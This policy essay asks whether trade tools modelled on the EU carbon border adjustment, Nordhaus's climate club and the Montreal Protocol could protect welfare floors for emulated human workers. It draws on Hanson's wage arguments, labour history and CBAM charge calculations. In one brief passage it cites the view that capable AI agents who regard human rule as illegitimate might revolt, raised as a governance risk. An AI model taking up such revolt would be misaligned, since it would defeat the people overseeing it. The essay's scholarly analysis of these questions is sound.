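# Climate clubs and border adjustments as models for conditioning trade on the treatment of emulated workers

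## Emulated workers, welfare floors and the problem of being undersold

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular human brain as software. A scanner would record the brain's structure in fine detail, and a computer would run models of all its cells, connected as they were in the original. If the scan and the models were good enough, the software would think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses *emulation* more narrowly than *simulation*, reserving it for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the processes in the brain that cause them. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

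Nobody is close to emulating a human. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "a few decades away" and full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly three to eight years away. Economists and philosophers writing about emulated workers are therefore conjecturing, however carefully, while the climate and trade policies that might serve as models for protecting those workers have track records or at least worked-out designs.

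An emulated worker is an emulation that someone runs to do economically useful work. Its treatment matters if it can suffer, and a faithful copy of a person plausibly could. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that sufficiently accurate human emulations would be conscious. If a country agreed and passed laws to protect emulations, its firms would compete with firms in places without such laws, and the economics of copying suggest that the competition would be fierce.

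### Why emulated work would sell at close to cost

The economist Robin Hanson, who calls an emulation an "em", has made the central argument since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not much mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her possessions or her job, so she considers whether it could earn enough to make its life worth living. If contract lawyers earn well, it could, even if it had to borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan out of wages. She agrees to be copied, which adds another contract lawyer to the market.

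The same reasoning applies to every further copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little, and she stops only when the wage reaches the least she would accept on a copy's behalf. Other emulated lawyers may refuse to copy themselves for so little, but the wage still falls if a few are willing and cannot collude. Pay then ends up near the lowest wage any one of them will accept, many of the earlier lawyers lose their work, and copies of a single person make up a large part of the profession. Human lawyers have never faced this because a new one takes decades to raise and train.

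In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from before Hanson's book on the subject, Hanson described where the wage settles as a sum of three costs. In symbols,

w = h + T/N + c

where h is the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one brain, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, N is the number of copies that share that training, and c is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. The middle term does most to separate emulations from people. If a legal education costs a million dollars and a million copies share it, it adds one dollar to the cost of each. With enough copies the wage is mostly hardware. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about a thousand scanned humans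 compete for jobs and about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reach a similar place by a shorter route: if makers keep producing digital minds until a mind's wage only just covers its cost, wages head towards what a machine needs to subsist.

Hanson's argument assumes that enough emulations will copy themselves to fill new openings and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another, according to a passage of the book reproduced by Econlib. It also assumes light regulation, mainly because that case is easier to analyse. The fall in wages might also take a long time. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, analyses the parallel case of artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can replace people in every kind of work. Barnett writes output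 as Y = AL^aK^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is technology. A competitive wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is aAL^(a−1)K^b. Since a is less than one, adding workers lowers the wage. But the new workers can also build factories and do research, which raises K and A and pushes the wage back up. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years and a two-in-three chance within a hundred.

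For a country that wants to protect emulations, the level of wages matters less than the gap between wages and the cost of running an emulation. While that gap is large, employers can pay for decent treatment out of it and stay in business. Once competition from copies has closed the gap, employers have to raise their prices to cover decent treatment.

### What a welfare floor would contain, and what it would cost

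A welfare floor is a legal minimum for how anyone may treat emulations. No legislature has drafted one, but Bostrom and Shulman have proposed much of what it could contain, mostly for digital minds in general. They would require informed consent to work from any mind capable of giving it. They would avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even minds that would approve of their own creation. They want reproduction regulated so that firms do not create minds whose lives would go badly. They also expect some laws, including those on minimum wages and worker safety, to apply inside computers. Others have proposed rest, protection from deletion and a right to run at a reasonable speed.

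Some parts of a welfare floor are cheap. Hanson told io9 that emulations need never feel physical pain or hunger, and that superb virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain that enjoys them. Running time is the expensive part, because hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to an emulation's speed and the hours it runs. An invented price of $1.00 for an hour of emulated work at human speed can illustrate the amounts involved.

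Rest is the clearest example. An emulation that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen occupies its hardware three times as long as a copy that works for eight hours and then ends. Hanson expects such short-lived copies to do most of the work for that reason. A law that gave every emulated worker sixteen hours off a day, run at full speed, would raise the price of an hour's work from $1.00 to $3.00.

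Protection from deletion is harder to price. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggests retiring copies at a thousandth of their working speed instead of ending them, and calls the cost very low. At the invented price of $1 an hour, retirement would cost $8.76 a year. But the copy may have worked for only eight hours, at a cost of $8.00, and its retirement has no natural end. Funding it indefinitely at 5% interest would take about $175, or about 22 times the cost of the shift. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thinks an emulation economy might, and interest rates kept pace, about a dollar would be enough. The duty could therefore be trivial or ruinous depending on the interest rate, and Hanson names low interest rates as one of the main obstacles to indefinite retirement.

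A stricter floor would cost more. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, an article on the views of the researcher Anders Sandberg, raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can interact properly with people outside the computer. That right would raise the annual cost from $8.76 to $8,760. In a passage quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, Sandberg also points out that a duty never to switch off a damaged emulation could leave society with many "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. By contrast, Bostrom and Shulman propose that developers of today's most advanced AI systems save enough information to reconstruct them later, and they consider about 0.1% of the cost of running a system a reasonable amount to spend on this. A floor that accepted storage in place of continued running would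 cost almost nothing. The drafters would have to decide whether storage protects a mind or only postpones the question of what it is owed, and most of the cost depends on that decision.

Consent rules and limits on copying also cost money, but less visibly. Limits on copying reduce N, so each copy must cover a larger share of the training cost. A consent rule excludes workers whom an employer could otherwise have compelled, though there may be very few of them, because in Hanson's account the market fills with copies of whoever will work for the least, and these copies do consent. Hanson sees little to regret in their low pay, since they prefer many poorer copies of themselves to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. Bostrom and Shulman see the same process as a reason to distrust consent, because an unusually compliant person could copy itself into "an enormous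 exploited underclass". If they are right, a floor must include the more expensive terms, such as hours of rest, and workers must not be able to sign them away.

### How a lax jurisdiction undersells a strict one

A lax jurisdiction is a country or territory with no floor, or with a lower or unenforced one. We can compare the trade measures using a single invented example. An hour of emulated work (an emulation-hour) costs $1.00 in the lax jurisdiction, and the floor adds $0.40 in a country that has one. A batch of engineering drawings worth $100 in the lax jurisdiction takes 70 emulation-hours to produce, which cost $70 there. The other $30 pays for things the floor does not affect.

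| | Lax jurisdiction | Country with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one emulation-hour | $1.00 | $1.40 |
| 70 emulation-hours | $70 | $98 |
| Everything else | $30 | $30 |
| Price of the output | $100 | $128 |

The floor adds $28. It is modest, since $0.40 an hour would buy 3.2 hours of full-speed rest after each eight-hour shift and nothing else. The sixteen-hour rest would add $140 to the same output. If tired emulations did worse work, employers would grant some rest anyway, and that rest would not count as a cost of the law. The $0.40 is the cost that remains after excluding it.

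A buyer who cares only about price takes the $100 drawings. Hanson made the general point in the io9 interview that minimum wages could put the jurisdictions that enact them at a disadvantage in a very competitive world. Hanson also predicted that if most places were slow and cautious about the first emulations, the new economy would grow in the few that were not, and those few would soon dominate the world. The workforce could move fast, because an emulation can travel over an ordinary communication line to any place with spare hardware, whereas a factory that leaves a strict country has to be rebuilt.

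Some of the work would stay where it is because signals take time to travel. Hanson estimates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A city already full of fast emulations could therefore charge a premium for being located there, and that premium might cover the cost of a welfare floor. Proximity would not protect work that can be delivered days later, such as drawings that a client orders on Monday and collects on Friday.

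Firms could also cheat without moving. In the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson supposes that an emulation costs $10 a year to create and earns $100, and argues that the difference would tempt people to run hidden copies as slaves. Hanson would prefer to let wages fall until the temptation disappears. Any costly protection creates a similar temptation, because an employer who secretly skips the rest periods saves the same $0.40 an hour as a competitor abroad. This is not a reason for a country to give up its floor, and Hanson's solution would not stop the treatment that the floor exists to prevent. But a country that cannot inspect the computers on its own territory cannot enforce a floor at home, and so has none to defend at the border.

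Hanson and the advocates of protection agree that a country acting alone is in a weak position. Hanson wrote in 1994 that without world government or strong multilateral agreements, some country would develop emulations whatever the others did. In 2012 he said that only drastic global intervention could stop wages from falling. Bostrom and Shulman do not want the most ethically concerned countries or companies to take on rules so burdensome that they can no longer compete, and would prefer multilateral action.

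### Three instruments and the argument for using them

A country that makes its factories pay for pollution faces a similar problem, since it can lose business to one that does not. Environmental policy offers three models.

- The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges importers of certain goods for the carbon emitted in making them, to match what producers inside the Union pay.
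- The climate club, a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, would put a uniform tariff on everything that non-members sell to members, whatever its carbon content.
- The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bars its members from trading those chemicals with states that have not joined.

Under either a climate-club or a border-adjustment model, countries with a common welfare floor for emulations would form a club and penalise trade with countries outside it.

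1. A welfare floor makes emulated work more expensive.
2. Competition from lax jurisdictions would erode the floor, because work would move to them or because governments would lower their standards to keep it.
3. Access to the club's market is worth more to a lax jurisdiction than the money it saves by having no floor.
4. The club can charge for the trade or block it.
5. The club can tell how firms abroad treat their emulations.
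6. The club may legitimately act on what it finds.
7. Therefore a club could hold up a floor that its members could not hold up alone.

The costs of rest and retirement support premise 1. "What kind of harm a trade measure would be correcting" covers premise 2 and discusses whether being undersold is the right complaint. The sections on the climate club and the Montreal Protocol test premise 3 against what outsiders would lose by staying out. Premise 4 comes up with the carbon border adjustment, which covers goods such as steel and cement, and again in "Charging for digital work that passes no customs post", where it is most doubtful. "Finding out how emulations abroad are treated" covers premise 5, and "Whether such measures would be lawful and fair" covers premise 6. The instruments do not depend equally on these premises. A charge matched to each import requires the club to know how many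 emulation-hours went into it and on what terms, while a tariff on all imports requires it to know only which countries keep the floor.

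## What kind of harm a trade measure would be correcting

A tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming everywhere, whichever country emits it. Economists call this kind of harm a global public bad. It gives each government a selfish reason to want other countries to cut their emissions and to leave the cutting to them. When an emulation in a lax jurisdiction suffers from working without rest, the harm falls mostly on the emulation itself and, unlike warming, doesn't cause harvests to fail in other countries.

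### Three complaints against a country without a floor

The climate analogy runs together three complaints that a country with a welfare floor could make about one without.

- **A public bad:** the other country's conduct harms people here.
- **Leakage:** work moves from places with rules to places without them. A buyer who chooses the $100 drawings over the $128 ones moves 70 hours of emulated work out of the floor's reach.
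- **Moral concern:** the treatment of emulations abroad is wrong in itself, whoever buys what they make.

If the two countries stopped trading altogether, a public bad such as warming would continue, since it does not depend on who buys the steel. Leakage between them would end. The moral complaint would be as strong as before, because emulations working for other customers would still suffer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws part of this distinction for AI in general, listing cross-border externalities separately from regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to escape stricter rules.

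Free-riding also works differently, because a country that refuses to cut emissions still benefits from the effect of other countries' cuts on the climate. A welfare floor gives rest only to emulations in the countries that adopt it, so a country that refuses to adopt one gains only some of those countries' customers. Countries with a floor benefit from its spread only if they care about emulations abroad or fear being undersold. Even that fear depends on people caring about emulations, because a country where nobody cared would have no floor to defend.

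That may be a weak foundation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, includes the view that people probably won't grant AI systems costly welfare rights unless people also benefit. They might benefit from a lower risk of revolt and theft. Saad, in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, suggests that capable AI agents who regard human rule over them as illegitimate might revolt, and a revolt could cross borders. Hanson worries that criminals could copy ordinary emulations against their will and run them in secret, so someone scanned in a country with a floor could have a captive copy in a country without one. Both dangers give even a selfish government a stake in how other countries behave. But they justify only part of a floor, mainly consent to copying and protection from the worst abuse. Neither is much of a reason to insist on hours of rest or a funded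 retirement.

### Saad's argument from externalities

An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on someone who has no part in agreeing to it. Saad applies the idea to digital minds, meaning AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake:

1. The price of a digital mind's services does not automatically include what the work costs the mind.
2. Companies pursue profit whatever the effect on the mind, and most consumers ignore its welfare.
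3. Some sales therefore benefit the company and the customer but do more harm than good overall, because the mind bears a cost and has no say.
4. Market failures of this kind call for governments to correct them.

Hanson's contract lawyer is a counterexample to premise 1. She refuses to be copied for less than would make the copy's life worth living, so the wage already includes the cost to the copy. The premise holds for an emulation that cannot refuse, and arguably for one that an employer chose because it would never refuse. The share of the market that the argument covers therefore depends on how many emulations genuinely consent.

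Premise 4 most naturally supports regulation by the country where the mind runs. A different country needs a further reason to intervene, and it has one when its own residents are the customers, because they are then parties to the harmful sale. A charge on emulated work that the club itself buys fits this reasoning well. A tariff on everything a lax jurisdiction sells, including its fruit and furniture, needs the additional premise that a club may pressure outsiders over what they do among themselves.

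### Which game states would be playing

Saad describes three collective-action problems among AI developers. In a race to the bottom, competition pushes developers to cut protections because they cost money. In an assurance game, each developer would take steps against grave harm if its rivals did, but none can be sure that the others will. In a volunteer dilemma, they all want shared infrastructure for monitoring welfare, but nobody wants to pay for it. A government can solve all three by penalising developers who skip protections, enforcing agreements and subsidising volunteers.

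Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition can lead to a future almost nobody would have chosen, and that world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defence could in principle prevent this. A trade club would be an attempt at such coordination among states, which have no government above them. Whether it could work depends on how much its potential members already want a minimum standard for the treatment of emulated workers.

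In a simple model, two identical countries each choose whether to have a floor. Let k be what a floor is worth to a country after subtracting its cost, leaving trade aside. If both countries have floors, each gets k. If neither does, each gets zero. If only one does, it loses business worth L, which leaves it with k − L, and its rival gains business worth G.

| Value of the floor | What each country does | The problem |
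|---|---|---|
| k below zero | Has no floor, whatever its rival does | Indifference |
| k above zero, below both G and L | Drops the floor, though both would gain by keeping it | Race to the bottom |
| k above G, below L | Keeps the floor if its rival does | Assurance game |
| k above L, below G | Keeps the floor only if its rival has none | Game of chicken |
| k above both G and L | Keeps the floor regardless | None |

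Countries would probably fall into different rows. G could be enormous for a small country with spare hardware that undercuts a large club, so a race is most likely to start with such a country. A large country that sells mainly to itself has less to gain or lose, and might keep its floor even if no other country did. The volunteer dilemma would arise inside the club, over inspection. Every member could use the findings no matter who paid for them, so members could free-ride on one another.

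Each trade instrument changes different quantities. A border charge equal to the cost of the floor raises the price of drawings made without the floor to $128 in the club's market, the same as drawings made under it. This pushes G and L towards zero in that market, which is enough for any country that wants a floor to keep it. The charge gives an indifferent country little reason to adopt the floor, because its exporters face the same $128 price whether they pay the charge or adopt the floor.

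A uniform tariff penalizes countries for staying outside, and it can bring in an indifferent country if the penalty exceeds the cost of the welfare floor plus the value of the business the country attracts by not having one. In Nordhaus's climate model, a country that joins suffers slightly less warming because of its own cuts. An indifferent country gets no such benefit from adopting a welfare floor, so its whole incentive to join has to come from the tariff. A ban on trade with non-parties relies on the same kind of pressure. The Montreal Protocol used such a ban, but states also had a reason to join that an emulation treaty would not give them, because they all needed the ozone layer.

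### How real the race to the bottom is

Researchers in different fields disagree about whether races to the bottom happen in human labour. In *Labor Law and the Race to the Bottom*, Willborn (2014) found that about 85% of American labour-law articles on the subject since 2001 accepted that they do, most of them uncritically, while 70% of the articles in economics and political science were sceptical.

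Counting articles measures opinion, but Willborn also argues that competition should spread labour rules that create more value than they cost. Compulsory insurance for injured workers, for example, may pay them faster and more cheaply than lawsuits would. Rules with a net cost are more vulnerable, though they can survive because some jobs cannot move and moving others is expensive. This is less reassuring for emulations, because the $0.40 an hour in the running example is a net cost by construction, and emulations, being software, could move more easily than almost any other workers.

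The most careful statistical test for a race to the bottom in union rights examines whether governments weaken these rights after their export competitors do. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi 2022) gives more weight to competitors that sold similar products in large volumes, and considers only cases where competitors' practices had worsened on the whole. Because countries influence one another in both directions, it uses the competitors' politics (how democratic they were and which parties governed) to isolate their effect on each country. A race would produce a positive coefficient, but neither estimate differs detectably from zero: 0.004 (standard error 0.025) in 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) in 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

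Earlier studies had found a race to the bottom in labor standards, and one of Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's variants, which sorted exports into very broad categories, gave a weak sign of one. They caution that their result covers competition for export markets and may not extend to competition for foreign investment. *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2021) offers some theoretical reassurance about investment. In its model of governments competing to host multinational firms, lower transaction costs alone leave workers' rights unchanged.

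Governments might also neglect emulations for reasons unrelated to exports. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes governments that all say they support responsible AI but put off concrete limits because they see themselves in an arms race. If a state ran unprotected emulations to keep up with a military rival, a border charge on engineering drawings would barely affect its decision.

The United States has tried something close to a common floor inside one market. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, rising to 30 cents a year later and 40 cents in 1945. Southern manufacturers were paying less than half of northern wages. Samuel McReynolds, a congressman from Tennessee, called the law "a tariff against southern goods" and predicted that southern workers would lose their jobs.

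*Assault on the Low-Wage Economy* (Wu, 2025) tested the prediction with newly digitised manufacturing censuses from 1937 and 1939, comparing industries in states where many workers had earned less than 30 cents an hour with the same industries in states where few had. Across 6,752 observations, greater exposure to the law was associated with larger falls in employment (a coefficient of −0.037) and in total wages paid (−0.038). These coefficients do not convert directly into a percentage of jobs, because the calculation multiplies exposure by employment. Wu's economic model is a better guide to the size of the effect. In the model, manufacturing's share of employment in the Southeast falls to about 80% of its previous level, or 88% if firms can change their production methods. The exact effect is uncertain because the census comparison uses only two years, with a recession between them.

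Wu's findings support one half of premise 2, since low pay was a real competitive advantage and a common floor reduced it. They give less support to the other half, because the employment figures don't show whether northern states would otherwise have cut their own standards. McReynolds also seems to have been partly right about who would be harmed, because some of the burden of the floor fell on the workers it was meant to protect.

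### When a smaller lax economy means fewer lives

If an emulation's job disappears, the emulation may never be created, whereas a southern mill worker who lost a job in 1939 went on living. Human labour reforms can also harm prospective workers, though less severely. In 2011 the United Arab Emirates began to let migrant workers change employers at the end of a contract without the first employer's permission. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, in an abstract that Blattman quotes, found that the reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country but reduced demand for new ones and lowered their pay.

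To see what this would mean for emulations, suppose buyers in the club order 1,000 batches of drawings a year, all from the lax jurisdiction, and the club then adds a $28 charge. At $128 a batch, they order only 800, half from each place. Suppose also that the whole $0.40 an hour pays for rest at full speed.

| Emulation-hours a year | Before the charge | After |
|---|---|---|
| Work without a floor | 70,000 | 28,000 |
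| Work under the floor | 0 | 28,000 |
| Rest under the floor | 0 | 11,200 |
| Total hours lived | 70,000 | 67,200 |

The fall of 42,000 in the first row would be a gain if it were measured in tonnes of carbon, but the value of a fall in emulations' hours depends on what those hours were like. Let u be the value to an emulation of an hour without the floor and p the value of an hour under it. On a total view in population ethics, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, the charge changes the sum by 39,200p − 42,000u. If unprotected lives are worse than nothing and protected ones are not, the charge is clearly good. If unprotected lives are worth living, the charge is good only when a protected hour is at least 7% better than an unprotected one. If the $0.40 went on paperwork instead of rest, the 11,200 hours would disappear and a protected hour would have to be more than 50%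 better.

Someone who instead holds an average view, which measures welfare per hour lived, would approve whenever p is greater than u. Someone who thinks that a happy life never begun is no loss to anyone would ignore the missing hours unless those hours would have been miserable.

Hanson thinks that most emulated lives would be worth living. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib, he notes that almost every animal, and almost every human until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence level. That is a fair reason not to assume that low pay makes a life not worth living. The argument is weaker for a copy that works one shift and ends, since hardly any human life was like that. Shulman and Bostrom strengthen the case for the total view by arguing that mass-produced digital minds could derive vast collective benefits, so preventing such minds from existing would be a serious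 loss.

Saad is more willing to accept fewer minds. Emulations will be cheap to copy but may be expensive to protect, so a state that promised them protection would have to limit their numbers to those it could protect. Saad also suggests that early governance might do best to focus on preventing their creation. For anyone who agrees, a tariff that only shrinks an economy with lax protections would still achieve part of its purpose. A club that wants emulations to live better would have to judge its tariff by how non-members treat them, since a fall in imports would be weak evidence of better treatment, and lift the tariff when treatment improves.

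### Hanson's objection that a floor makes slavery pay

The objection comes from *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, the post on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* with the example of an emulation that costs $10 a year to create and earns $100. Hanson draws on a passage by the economist Paul Krugman about Russian serfdom. Krugman reasons that enslaving a worker is profitable only if a free worker's wage is well above the cost of keeping a slave. Wages in crowded medieval Europe were not that high, and serfdom faded. In sixteenth-century Russia, new land opened up, labour became scarce, and landowners bound peasants to the land to avoid paying them more. A minimum wage or a limit on copying would also hold the price of emulated work above its cost, so Hanson expects it to increase the temptation to enslave.

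The historical premise that scarce labour leads to more coercion has decent support. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, used the uneven death toll of three Baltic plagues to study thousands of Estonian serf labour contracts, and found that labour scarcity substantially increased coercion. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, found the same tendency across 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757, where more land per worker meant more coercion on balance.

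But scarcity can also help workers, as many historians think it did in western Europe after the Black Death. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain how both can happen. In their model, a worker who refuses a job gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the worker's best alternative and g is the amount of coercion the employer chooses, measured as the harm inflicted before the worker escapes. Scarce labour raises the price of output, which makes forced effort more profitable, but it also raises ū, which makes workers harder to coerce. Coercion increases only if the effect on price is larger than the effect on alternatives. Raster's results fit this, since scarcity did most harm where serfs had few alternatives.

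A welfare floor could therefore work in either direction. Limits on copying raise the price of emulated work, while a right to leave an employer, with hardware to move to, gives workers better alternatives. Hanson's objection is strongest against a floor that raises wages without letting workers leave. It also partly applies to better designs, because a copy that nobody knows about cannot use a right to leave.

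The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that low wages would protect emulations anyway. On Econlib, Caplan argues that most people would not see emulations as human, and that employers could copy the most docile minds, give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives to learn what they can do, and threaten the rest with pain if they do less. If pain extracts more work per hour, slavery pays even when free workers earn bare subsistence, and Hanson's remedy of letting wages fall achieves nothing. (Caplan also thinks that emulations would not be conscious, and so is untroubled by the prospect.)

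Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery* that the threat of pain works for jobs like rowing a galley or picking cotton, but that most emulated jobs would be complex and depend on motivation that slavery would damage. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that parts of the post's history of slavery were wrong or open to dispute. One doubtful claim is that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, when the 1860 census put them at roughly a third of the people in the slave states. Hanson's argument about complex work does not depend on that figure.

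If Hanson is right about complex work, his objection to a floor becomes weaker. Under the floor in the running example, a free emulation costs $1.40 an hour and a hidden slave costs $1.00. Slavery then pays only if the slave produces more than 71% as much as the free worker, before counting the cost of hiding it. In Hanson's example, where the costs are $100 and $10, a slave needs to produce only 10% as much. With the sixteen-hour rest, a free emulation costs $3.00 an hour and the figure is 33%. A more generous floor makes slavery more tempting, but a modest one creates much less temptation than Hanson's numbers suggest.

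A border charge would give foreign firms the same incentive to lie about keeping the floor. A firm that admits it has no floor would pay the charge, and one that keeps the floor would pay the cost of keeping it, but one that falsely claims to keep it would avoid both expenses.

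## A charge matched to how each import was made: the carbon border adjustment

The carbon border adjustment gives foreign producers a reason to tell the same kind of lie, because a steelmaker that understates its emissions pays less at the EU's border. Much of the adjustment's design is meant to prevent this. The charge builds on the EU's emissions trading system, a market in which power stations and heavy industry must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments auction many of the allowances and give others away, mainly to industries that foreign rivals might otherwise undersell. The EU is gradually replacing the free allowances with the border charge on those rivals' goods.

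### How the EU calculates the charge

CBAM covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) requires firms to get authorisation before importing these goods. To qualify, a firm must have a clean customs and tax record and enough money to meet its obligations. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) later exempted anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes a year, though the exemption doesn't apply to electricity or hydrogen. This frees the vast majority of importers while keeping at least 99% of the emissions within the scheme.

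The importer then declares the embedded emissions of its goods. These are the greenhouse gases released in making them and, for some goods, in generating the electricity the factory used. The importer can prove the actual figure or accept a default value.

Proof requires an accredited verifier to check the factory's data. The verifier must visit the factory unless the Commission allows an exception in a justified case. A foreign producer can also register its factory with the Commission, pay for a single verification and share the result with all its European customers. Electricity normally gets a default value because a buyer can't easily tell which power station supplied it.

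Each combination of country and product has its own default value. *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, from ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, puts the mark-up on most of these values at 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. Fertilisers get only 1% a year. The mark-up matters because importers can choose between using the default and proving actual emissions. If the default were the average, importers would prove the emissions of cleaner factories and use the average for dirtier ones, and the EU would charge for fewer tonnes than the factories had emitted.

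For each tonne declared, the importer buys a certificate at the average auction price of EU allowances. The Commission set the price at €75.36 for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026. The EU limits the number of allowances but sells as many certificates as importers need.

Two things reduce the bill. One is any carbon price already paid abroad. The other is an adjustment for the free allowances that European producers still receive, without which importers would pay for emissions that their European rivals could emit for nothing. In simplified form:

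charge per tonne of product = P × (E − sB) − A

where P is the certificate price, E is the embedded emissions, B is the benchmark the EU uses to hand out free allowances, s is the share of those allowances that remains, and A is the carbon price paid abroad.

Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the benchmark is 1.4. The EU has cut free allowances by 2.5% for 2026, so s is 0.975. The importer pays for 2 − (0.975 × 1.4) = 0.635 tonnes, or €47.85. If the importer can't prove the steel's emissions and the default value is 2.5 tonnes, the mark-up raises that value to 2.75 and the charge becomes €104.37. With no free allowances left, the charge on the verified steel would be €150.72 at the same certificate price. The charge is due to rise every year until it matches the EU carbon price at the start of 2034, according to AEA's *EU institutions reach deal on CBAM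 simplification*.

### Where the mechanism stands in December 2026

Importers have owed the charge on goods brought in since 1 January 2026, but none has paid it yet. Member states will start selling certificates on 1 February 2027, and importers must hand in the certificates for their 2026 imports by 30 September 2027.

In November 2026 the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/2498 settled which foreign carbon prices importers can deduct (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). It recognises schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other countries. A scheme must bind producers and apply to exports as well as domestic sales. An independent certifier must confirm what the producer paid, although importers can instead use a default carbon price published by the Commission.

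Rebates and free allowances don't count as payment. If a country's carbon price is €10 a tonne but a factory gets nine-tenths of its allowances free, the factory has paid only €1 a tonne. Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026) reports that in China's carbon market, too, only allowances that firms paid for can reduce the charge.

Norway and Iceland will also join the border adjustment on 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). The Norwegian Environment Agency's *CBAM* (2026) gives the same date for importers in Norway.

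On 1 December 2026 the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to some products made from steel and aluminium, an agreement announced in the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). A charge on steel alone gives manufacturers a reason to make steel goods outside the EU and import them finished. The Commission had proposed adding 180 products. The deal adds 417 from January 2028, and EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives three tests for choosing them:

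- carbon costs make up at least 5% of the product's total cost;
- imports make up at least 10% of the EU market;
- production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The extension would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The Council and Parliament still have to adopt it formally. The extension would also create a procedure for temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). A club defending a welfare floor would probably face demands for similar exemptions whenever its charge made something scarce or expensive.

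### What the charge has changed so far

It is too early to measure much effect on trade. No one has yet bought a certificate, and the 2026 charge in the steel example is less than a third of what it would be without free allowances. Any change in imports during 2026 would mostly reflect paperwork and expectations of future costs. The Commission's first full report on the mechanism is due by the end of 2027.

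The trial period from 2023 to 2025, when importers reported emissions but paid nothing, revealed problems with the paperwork. A small share of importers accounted for nearly all the emissions, and importers struggled to find out what carbon price their suppliers had paid. The 50-tonne exemption and the default carbon prices are responses to those problems.

CBAM may also encourage other countries to price carbon. If a Turkish steelmaker must pay for its emissions anyway, the Turkish government would rather collect the money than let the EU collect it. But a list of recognised schemes is weak evidence of this effect. South Korea's carbon market opened in 2015, eight years before the EU adopted CBAM, and Britain set up its own market when it left the EU's. Turkey's scheme is newer, and Turkey sells a lot of steel to the EU, so CBAM probably had some influence there.

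CBAM does not protect European firms when they sell outside Europe. They lose their free allowances, while their rivals in those markets pay no charge. The Commission has proposed a temporary fund to help industries at risk, financed with a quarter of CBAM's revenue in 2028 and 2029. A club with a welfare floor would have the same problem. Its $128 drawings would compete on equal terms inside the club, but outside it they would compete with drawings at $100.

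### The same charge for emulated work

Nobody has enacted a border adjustment for emulated workers, but the carbon version suggests a formula:

charge = embedded emulation-hours × (cost of the club's floor per hour − cost of protections already borne abroad per hour)

For the drawings in the running example, an exporter that provides no protections pays 70 × $0.40 = $28, which brings the price to $128. If the exporter already spends $0.15 an hour on protections, the drawings cost $110.50 to produce, and the charge on the remaining $0.25 an hour is 70 × $0.25 = $17.50, which also brings the price to $128. An exporter that spends more than $0.40 an hour owes nothing and gets no refund.

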